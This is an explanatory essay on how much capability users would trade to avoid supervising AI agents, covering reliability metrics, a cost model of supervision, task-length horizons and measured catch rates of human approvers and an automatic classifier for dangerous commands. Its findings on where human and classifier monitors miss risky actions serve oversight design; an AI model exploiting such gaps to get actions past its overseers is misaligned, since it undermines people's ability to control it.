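# How much capability users will give up to avoid supervising AI

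## The choice between capable AI that must be watched and limited AI that can be left alone

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. It might edit files, run commands, search the web or book a flight. Agents make mistakes that somebody has to deal with. For example, a bookkeeper might have 200 supplier invoices to match against a year of bank payments. One agent can process any invoice and finishes the job in five minutes, but its maker tells customers to check the result. Another takes an hour and can't process handwritten invoices or foreign currencies, but it is reliable enough on the rest that nobody needs to check. The bookkeeper can use the fast agent and spend part of the morning checking its work, or use the slow one, match the excluded invoices by hand and do other work while it runs.

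How many people would take the slow agent, and how slow or narrow it could become before they changed their minds, depends on how long checking takes, how much they lose by waiting, and how many errors the checker misses. A short formula can combine these factors. Some difficulties arise before any calculation, because "reliable" and "oversight" each have several meanings and most of the evidence concerns choices that only resemble the bookkeeper's.

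### Capability and reliability

Capability here means how hard and varied a system's tasks can be, and how fast it can do them, when it is at its best. Reliability means how consistently it does the tasks it accepts correctly. A system that declines to answer or act when it is not sure enough, which researchers call abstention, is less capable because it does fewer tasks, but it may be more reliable on the tasks it still accepts. The slow agent in the example gives up capability for reliability in this way.

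Two agents with the same benchmark score can need different amounts of supervision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. Out of 100 tasks, the first might always succeed on the same 60 and always fail on the other 40, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. The researchers measure consistency by running each task repeatedly, computing (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and averaging the results over all the tasks. The first agent scores 1 because p is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0.2², or 0.04, because p is always 0.6. A user who knew which 60 tasks the first agent could do could delegate them without checking the results, but would have to check every output from the second.

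The measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1. Consistency makes an agent reliable, in the sense used here, only when the agent or its user can tell which tasks it will get right. Confidence scores can help. If an agent is more confident when it is right, a user can accept its most confident work without review and check the rest, even when the percentages are inaccurate.

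Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and file-handling tasks from one benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, with five runs of each. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the quality of the model's confidence estimates. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved substantially but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the more open-ended tasks. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although the larger ones generally did better on robustness and calibration. Capability and reliability can therefore improve at different rates without there being a trade-off between them. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general.

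One objection is that a capable enough model will also be reliable, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that people keep setting harder ones. Their reply seems right for work at the edge of what models can do, but it is less convincing for routine work that models have since mastered, where greater capability may already have made them reliable.

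An AI's capability does not determine how much a person has to be involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined jobs.

### What supervision demands

Supervision is the effort people spend approving an AI's actions, watching it work or checking its output. The maker of a supervised system expects a person to do some of this, while the maker of an unsupervised system intends people to leave it alone within stated limits.

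Approval means the agent stops before an action and waits for a yes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before every file write and terminal command. According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a developer therefore cannot start a large task and walk away. Each approval takes a single click, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an approver who must judge each step as an expert in the task, anticipate side effects, and keep in mind both the agent's plan and what it has already done.

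Watching an AI work means paying attention for a long time to something that mostly goes well, and people are bad at this. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of research on sustained attention, cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Developers seem to avoid watching live when they can. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely monitored an agent as it ran. They glanced at the logs or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. One said that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

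Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) later got a different result in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2% reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping an agent while it worked, and 30.8% reported reviewing changes step by step. The two findings may be compatible, because the developers in the earlier interviews had split their work into small, quick tasks that left little to watch, and a person can interrupt an agent occasionally without following it throughout. Both studies rely on what people remember and report about their own habits.

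Checking afterwards frees the person while the agent runs but moves the effort to the end. Just over half of the respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues did this. It can be slow. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read their own code much faster than other people's, and that they had to reread everything after each correction because the agent might have changed other parts. The checker also needs to be suspicious of work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people programming with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign.

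About half of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey set limits before the agent starts, for example on which directories it may touch. Setting limits takes work, but one set can serve for many tasks and may reduce the need to watch. One respondent wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools so as not to have to pay attention all the time. Much like the bookkeeper's slow agent, such an agent would have less reach but need less watching.

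*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles in overseeing AI. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in when needed, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. The person over the loop need not be the agent's user, so a company can let its staff leave an agent alone while an auditor reviews the monthly totals.

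### Not supervising, and wanting somebody to supervise

Surveys about control over AI often mix people's wish not to supervise AI themselves with their wish that somebody would. The bookkeeper, faced with rereading 200 invoices, has the first wish, and the bookkeeper's suppliers might well have the second, since an error could delay their payments. The same person can hold both wishes, and a high figure for one is little evidence about the other.

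Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about using AI to decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make these decisions without human supervision, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, would not let AI be involved at all. But respondents would mostly be subject to these decisions, while a manager, a loan officer or a parole board would supervise the AI. Because asking for supervision takes respondents no effort, their answers are poor evidence of whether they would accept a slower assistant to avoid checking its work.

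*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) is more relevant because it concerns agents that would work for the respondent. It reports a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI, who each judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while people kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. This preference is ambiguous, because someone who asks for final authority may want to inspect every result, or may only want the right to step in and expect to use it rarely. Even an unsupervised system can offer that right, for example through a stop button. A clearer survey question would specify who has to supervise the AI, how long it takes and what happens if they skip it.

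### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preference, which is what people say they want or would choose in a hypothetical case, from revealed preference, which is what their purchases, settings and use imply they want. Either can be used to estimate willingness to pay, which is the most money, time or capability a person would give up for a feature. If the bookkeeper would wait one hour for the slow agent but not two, then, leaving aside the refused invoices, not having to check the work is worth between 55 and 115 minutes of extra delay to that person.

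The usual weakness of stated preferences is that people don't have to act on them. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* pooled 77 studies of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually would. People generally overstate the amount. Surveys about supervising AI could plausibly also err in the other direction, understating what people would give up to avoid it, because respondents may forget how tedious checking is or imagine doing it more diligently than they would on a busy day. A discrete choice experiment, which asks people to choose repeatedly between options with different features, forces them to weigh one feature against another, but some of the bias can remain if the choices are hypothetical.

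The reasons behind users' purchases and settings are often unclear. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which behaviour is more likely to depart from people's real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that trade the present against the future. Most of these apply to AI agents. Many users presumably keep the default permission setting, and newcomers have not yet learned how often the agent errs.

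Fatigue and deadlines add to the problem. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the generated code and shipped it once a test worked. In a usage log, that person would look like someone happy to leave the AI unsupervised. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

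Purchase data, however much is collected, shows preferences only among products on sale. If nobody sells a slow, narrow, dependable agent, sales figures can't show how much demand there is for one.

### The ideal test

To settle the question, a study would give the same people two agents for their own work, a fast one they must check and a slow one they can leave alone. They would use each for a few weeks, to learn what checking the fast agent is like and gain some grounds for trusting the slow one, and then choose between them for each task. The researchers would vary the slow agent's speed and the range of tasks it accepts. The point at which a person switched agents would show how much capability that person would give up to avoid supervision.

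The two systems would have to be alike in everything else, including price, interface and maker. The error rate is the hardest to match. If the slow agent's finished work had fewer mistakes than the fast agent's work after an ordinary check, people might choose the slow agent for its accuracy rather than to avoid supervision. A fair comparison therefore gives the slow agent's work the same error rate as the fast agent's checked work.

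Participants would have to keep the time they saved and bear the consequences of any mistakes. Otherwise they could use the fast agent without checking its work. The researchers would also need to record how often people checked the slow agent anyway. Someone who does not believe the slow agent is safe to leave alone gains little from it, and would reject it for a different reason than someone who does not mind checking.

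Hardly any study meets all these conditions. Most surveys attach no consequences to the answers, and usage records seldom include the slow alternative. Car buyers spend real money, but they choose a brand, a price and a body shape at the same time.

### Driving automation levels

Companies still sell this choice most openly in cars, and the industry has standard terms for it. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as stop-and-go freeway traffic. The person at the wheel need not supervise but must be ready to take over when the car signals them to. At Level 4, the car does all the driving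 within its limits and brings itself to a safe state if something fails, so the person may sleep. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "you ride".

SAE International's driving automation levels rank how much attention a car needs, not how capable it is. SAE treats the conditions under which a system works separately from the user's role, and notes that driverless shuttles on enclosed courses, such as those at airports, have operated at Level 4 for decades. Such a shuttle can do far less than a Level 2 car that handles ordinary motorways.

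The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the user, regardless of what the user does. A driver who stops watching the road while using a driver-assistance feature is still the driver. Similarly, 40.2% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey let a coding agent run with little active monitoring, but this does not make the agent an unsupervised system.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code loosely resembles Level 3 driving automation. A classifier reviews each action, allows those it rates as safe and blocks the risky ones. The user gets a request only if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. The resemblance is limited because Anthropic warns that some risky actions may still get through and recommends using the mode in isolated environments. For cars, the practical choice has been between Level 2 systems that work on many kinds of road and Level 3 systems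 that work on few, and some carmakers have since withdrawn their Level 3 systems.

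## A model of when giving up capability is worth it

Suppose a correctly finished task is worth V to the user, and the AI succeeds with probability p. A failure that nobody catches costs L, perhaps because the company pays a supplier twice. Supervision takes m hours, and an hour of the supervisor's attention is worth w. The supervisor notices and stops a share d of the failures, called the catch rate. Repairing a caught failure costs r, after which the user gets the task's full value. On average, a supervised task is worth

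pV + (1 − p)[d(V − r) − (1 − d)L] − wm

and an unwatched one is worth

pV − (1 − p)L.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from supervision, (1 − p)d(V + L − r) − wm. Supervision is worth the time when the AI fails often enough and the supervisor catches enough of the failures.

In an illustrative case, a task is worth $100 and an AI succeeds at it 90% of the time. An uncaught failure loses $200, while a caught one can be repaired for $20. Supervision takes 15 minutes from someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, so it costs $15. If the supervisor catches 80% of failures, the task is worth $77.40 on average with supervision and $70 without it, so this user is better off supervising.

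A narrow system that succeeds on 99% of the tasks it accepts yields $97 per accepted task without supervision. If the tasks it refuses are worth nothing to the user, it matches the supervised system when it accepts 77.4/97, or about 80%, of all tasks. So the user would give up at most about 20% of tasks to use it.

### Keeping the capable system and not watching it

The result changes if the supervisor catches only 13.6% of failures, a rate researchers measured for dangerous commands, not ordinary errors. A supervised task is then worth $58.80, less than the $70 from leaving the same system unsupervised. Catching those failures saves about $3.80 per task, while supervision costs $15. With these numbers, supervision pays only if the catch rate is above 54%.

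This user's best alternative to the narrow system is to use the capable one without supervision. Switching to the narrow system is worth losing up to about 28% of tasks. If an employer required supervision anyway, the limit would be 39%, because the narrow system would then be the only way to avoid checking. Poor supervision therefore increases how much capability people will give up for reliability, but the increase is smaller when they can choose not to supervise.

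In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe demand for AI agents as a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the effort of making them. They predict that people will use agents partly for decisions of similar or even lower quality that take far less effort, but say it is unclear how this demand will translate into willingness to pay. If they are right, a user who declines to supervise an agent may not trust it much but may still prefer to accept its mistakes rather than check its work.

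Higher stakes make this option less attractive. If an uncaught failure costs $900 instead of $200, the capable system is worth nothing on average when left alone, and slightly less than nothing with a supervisor who catches 13.6% of failures. The narrow system still yields $90 per accepted task, so this user would take it however many tasks it refused. A supervisor who catches 80% of failures would still get $63.40 from the capable system, and would give up only 30% of tasks. Supervision is never the best choice with the weaker supervisor. When losses are small, it is better to leave the capable system alone, and when they are large enough for supervision to help, it is better not to use that system. These figures are all averages, and someone who fears a rare disaster would give up more.

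### What happens to the refused tasks

Refused tasks are usually still worth something. The bookkeeper, for example, can match the handwritten invoices by hand. If doing a refused task by hand leaves a net value of $40, the user in the first example would give up 34% of tasks instead of 20%. A user who can afford both systems doesn't have to give up anything, since the supervised system can do whatever the narrow one refuses.

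Which tasks the system refuses also matters. The 90% success rate could be an average of 99% on the easiest four-fifths of tasks and 54% on the rest. Without supervision, the system would then lose an average of $38 per hard task. If it declined those tasks, its average value over all tasks would rise from $70 to $77.60, even though it would be no better at any of them. Passing the hard tasks to the supervisor who catches 80% of failures would raise the average to about $87.60. Here the user gives up very little by accepting a narrower system, because the lost capability was harmful without supervision.

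### Slower instead of narrower

Waiting usually costs less per hour than paying attention, because the user can do something else in the meantime. Suppose supervision takes time m and costs w per hour, and delay costs c per hour. If a slow agent's unchecked work is as good as a fast agent's checked work, the longest extra delay worth accepting is m × w/c. With 15 minutes of supervision at $60 an hour and delay at $5 an hour, the limit is three hours. If the slow agent also succeeds 99% of the time, as the narrow system does, the user would wait about 55 minutes longer, but for better results and not to avoid supervision.

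The cost of delay usually varies. It can be close to zero overnight and very high just before a deadline, so the same person might accept a slow agent at six in the evening and refuse it at nine the next morning. The acceptable wait also depends on the number of tasks. Ten agents can run at once, so the user waits only once, but checking ten results takes ten times as long as checking one. If delaying the whole batch still costs $5 an hour, the acceptable wait rises from three hours for one task to 30 hours for ten. Slow, dependable systems are therefore most worthwhile for large batches of work that nobody needs soon.

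### How much shorter the tasks must be

A developer can also make an agent more reliable by limiting it to shorter tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs, and the AI is typically several times faster. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

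Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into another. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays exponentially, as a radioactive isotope does, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The horizon at success rate q is

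T_q = T_50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5).

An agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80%, 1.5 hours at 90% and about 9 minutes at 99%. In Ord's explanation, the horizon shrinks because a long task is a chain of subtasks, one failure ruins the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

On this model, going from 90% to 99% reliability, as in the worked example, limits the user to tasks about a tenth as long. That is a much larger sacrifice than the 20% or 28% of tasks that the user would give up, unless most of the user's tasks are already short. Cutting a long task into ten pieces doesn't help by itself, because if each piece succeeds 99% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 90% of the time. Somebody would have to check the work between pieces.

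The alternative is to wait for better models. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, which put the 99% horizon about four years behind the 50% horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that pace, the lag would be about 22 months.

### Testing the constant failure rate

The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's measurements show a larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes the constant-rate model predicts. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons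 across AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, while the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

More recent models are harder to use as a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether the 80% horizon is a third or a fifth as long. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes longer tasks. Faisal reports that the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week. If that means a 50% horizon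 of 40 hours, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes.

Ord has since stopped assuming a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's newer view that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on", where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute. Later analysts fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. Its shape parameter is 1 when the rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. Zhao cites an estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. GPT-5's two horizons imply a shape parameter of about 0.67.

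For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means more of the failures come early, so short tasks are less safe. The table below starts from a 10-hour horizon at 50% success. Its last two columns use a Weibull curve and the log-logistic curve that METR fits, both matched to the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | METR's type of curve |
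|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the doubling time.

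A more basic objection to all three columns is that they treat tasks of the same length as equally hard. Zhao proves that the failure rate can appear to fall across a mix of tasks even when each task has a constant rate, some high and some low. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote to the original paper. METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length do differ a great deal in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

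This is encouraging for designers of unsupervised systems, because a limit on length would exclude all of these tasks, while a limit on the kind of task might keep the third that GPT-5 always completed. But METR runs each task only six times, which is thin evidence that GPT-5 would always succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all six runs about half the time.

Studies that vary task length disagree about whether agents fail at a constant rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three types of curve in 36 combinations of model and task, and exponential decay, which a constant rate produces, fitted best in 28. In the others, strong models were nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. That pattern would suit an unsupervised system well if its maker could find the length at which the failures begin. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that most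 of its ten models declined faster than a constant rate predicts. One model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant rate would predict 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. However, average success across the ten models was slightly higher on the longest tasks than on the next longest.

Zhao's own experiments show one way the constant rate can fail. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic in which every step could be checked. It got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Longer tasks can therefore be harder from the start, in which case limiting their length would improve reliability more than the constant-rate model predicts.

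Shortening tasks may achieve little, though, in the range that matters for many everyday jobs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs than 2-minute tasks. If that is right, a developer who cut the limit from 30 minutes to 3 would give up a lot of capability and gain almost no reliability.

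Real work may be less forgiving than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With a constant failure rate, that implies an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Ratios in Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the actual figure at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, whereas extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives nearly 27 hours. Horizons may be this short partly because some delegated tasks are impossible or badly specified. If 5% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, limiting task length cannot make a system 99% reliable. The system would have to recognise those tasks and decline them.

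### Economic models of supervision

The formula treats the value of the supervisor's time as fixed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human checking will become the scarce input as AI improves. They assume that the cost of automating work falls exponentially with more computing power and accumulated knowledge, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. In the worked example, a person with an eight-hour day can supervise 32 tasks. If agents can do 500, supervising one task means leaving another unwatched or undone, so an hour of the person's attention becomes worth more than their hourly wage. That should raise demand for systems that people can leave unsupervised.

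The model's weak point is its assumption that people will keep doing the verification. If an automatic checker caught 80% of failures at no cost, the capable system would be worth $92.40 per task, and the user would give up only about 5% of tasks to use the narrow one. Software tests already check some code automatically. But an automatic checker has to catch errors that the agent missed, which is presumably hardest on the open-ended tasks where people need the most help.

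Catalini and colleagues also expect profits to move towards businesses that insure the outcomes of AI work. If the agent's maker covered the $200 loss at no extra charge, the user would get $90 from an unsupervised task and $81.40 from a supervised one, and so would stop checking. Failures would still happen, but the maker would pay for them and would therefore have a reason to build a system that refuses risky tasks.

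Farmers faced an older version of this choice with crop robots, which sow, weed or harvest without a driver but which some laws require a person to supervise on site. In *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023) looked for the level of supervision that a profit-maximising farmer would choose if no law set it. They note that autonomous machines can lower production costs, but that constant on-site supervision often makes them more expensive than conventional farming. They also point to cases where more supervision raises profits even when the law doesn't require it, because the robot or the field operation needs frequent human intervention.

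Both findings fit the formula, in which the benefit of supervision grows with the failure rate, while legally required supervision costs the same for good and bad machines. In the worked example, compulsory supervision would cut the value of the 99% reliable system from $97 to about $84 per task, even with a supervisor who catches 80% of failures. The user would then give up only 8% of tasks to have that system, compared with 20% if the law let them run it unsupervised. The comparison with office work is loose, since a stuck robot is much easier to notice than a wrong entry in a ledger.

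## What supervision costs people and how much it catches

Whether a person gains from supervising an AI depends mainly on how long it takes and what share of the AI's mistakes they catch. Researchers have measured both, but rarely in the same study. Estimates of the time come mostly from surveys of office workers, while evidence on the share caught comes from experiments and software companies' records.

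### Hours spent checking

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues) gives the most detailed breakdown of the time, based on a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. It reports 6.4 hours a week of "botsitting", the researchers' word for all the work of making AI usable. Workers spend 2.2 of those hours supervising the AI's output, 2.3 giving it background information, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on other chores. Quoting 6.4 hours as supervision time therefore overstates it about threefold.

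An AI that nobody had to supervise would still need the background information, but it would save the 2.2 hours and, if it made few mistakes, much of the debugging. The burden of supervision is therefore between 2.2 and 3.9 hours a week, or about $130 to $235 for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour.

These figures are probably too high for most workers. The respondents estimated their own hours, and the sample leans towards senior staff, technology companies and people who use AI a lot. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), which announced the survey, reports that they also said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Official US figures for time saved are much lower. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 56% of those who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had saved them two hours or less. Glean also has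 a commercial interest in the results, since it sells software that gives AI tools background information about a company.

Other vendors' surveys define the burden differently. Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026) reports a survey by Workday, which sells personnel software, in which 85% of respondents saved between one and seven hours a week with AI but lost about 37% of that time to correcting, rewriting and verifying. The loss is between about 20 minutes and two and a half hours a week. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US business users and put the burden at 4.5 hours a week, but this includes fixing AI output as well as checking it. For someone who uses AI heavily at work, two or three hours a week of checking seems a reasonable guess.

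### Mental strain

An hour of checking may also be more tiring than an hour of other work. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026), the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry".

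These are self-reported correlations from a consultancy, and they don't show that supervision caused the strain. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI work and feel more tired. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes the survey's question about brain fry, which covered fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools", so someone worn out by writing prompts all day would also have said yes. The survey's closest measure of how much the strain matters to workers is whether they intended to quit, which 34% of those with brain fry did, compared with 25% of the others. But people who already dislike their jobs may be quicker to report fatigue.

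AI may still reduce a person's total workload even though it adds checking. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 44 software practitioners in nine organisations, who said their work was shifting from writing code towards guiding and checking AI. It could not determine whether their overall mental load had gone up or down. That matters to someone deciding whether to use AI at all, but less to someone choosing between an AI they have to supervise and one they don't, because the second removes the checking either way.

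### Why checking is hard

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues that checking a finished answer is a different task from producing one and no simpler, though it looks easier (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity*, 2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association). She uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy that checking takes. People writing a report usually know when it is good enough, but people checking one find it hard to tell when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

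People who check AI's work also know the material less well than if they had written it themselves. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Other research shows that people find easily readable text more credible, and AI writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. In one study, the AI's explanations helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

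Once a person finds an error, somebody has to correct it and check the result again. In research that Feigh cites, people were less likely to fix a mistake they had already found if the fix took more work. Supervision is therefore less valuable when errors are hard to fix, both because correcting them takes more work and because some people will notice an error and leave it.

People check anyway partly because they remain responsible for the result. In 1985, the cognitive engineer David Woods described this as a double bind, in which the automation has practical authority but the human keeps responsibility. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported working harder with AI and having to read its output line by line because they were accountable for it. People in this position may keep checking even a more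 reliable system unless somebody else accepts responsibility for its mistakes.

### Why attention fades when errors are rare

People get worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who almost never find anything learn to give up sooner. Feigh adds that when people keep finding nothing wrong, checking feels unproductive and they gradually become less vigilant.

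This research suggests that the catch rate falls as the AI improves, whereas the formula in the previous section treats it as fixed. A better AI also needs less supervision, so the lower catch rate matters most when a rare failure would be very expensive. In the worked example, supervising a task costs $15. If the AI fails on 1% of tasks and the supervisor catches 80% of the failures, supervision pays only if catching one saves more than $1,875. If the catch rate drops to 50%, that figure rises to $3,000.

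An experiment with recruiters showed that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly varied the quality of their AI's recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. The study predates ChatGPT, but people have just as much incentive to relax when using newer systems.

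It can be right to check a better AI less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out how long someone should check if each extra minute finds a constant fraction of the remaining errors. They should stop when the chance of a remaining error is too low to justify another minute. With a better AI, they reach that point sooner, which saves time but leaves the quality of the finished work unchanged. Quality rises only once the AI's own error rate falls below the stopping point, and then nobody should check at all. On this account, a better AI never makes the finished work worse, so Dell'Acqua's recruiters must have cut their effort by more than the better recommendations justified.

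Users also have to check an AI's work for a while to learn that it no longer needs checking. *Counting the Bandages* uses the rule of thumb that after n tasks without a failure, a user can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. In its worked example, the supervisor catches 80% of failures, and supervision is no longer worthwhile once the AI fails on fewer than 6.7% of tasks. To be confident that the AI has reached that level, the user would need to see about 45 tasks in a row without a failure, which would take about 11 hours at 15 minutes per check. Even a system meant to run unsupervised therefore needs supervision at first, unless its user is willing to rely on the maker's word or someone else's tests.

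### How many dangerous commands people stop

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of supervision. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its requests for permission to act. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

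The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits the research on fading attention, but part of the drop may have occurred because testers who approved everything quickly got through more requests, so more of the late decisions were theirs.

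The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, so having a person approve every action as well would have raised the total to 89.6%. They caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so the ones that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a human reviewer's overall catch rate overstates how much they will catch of what an automatic check lets through.

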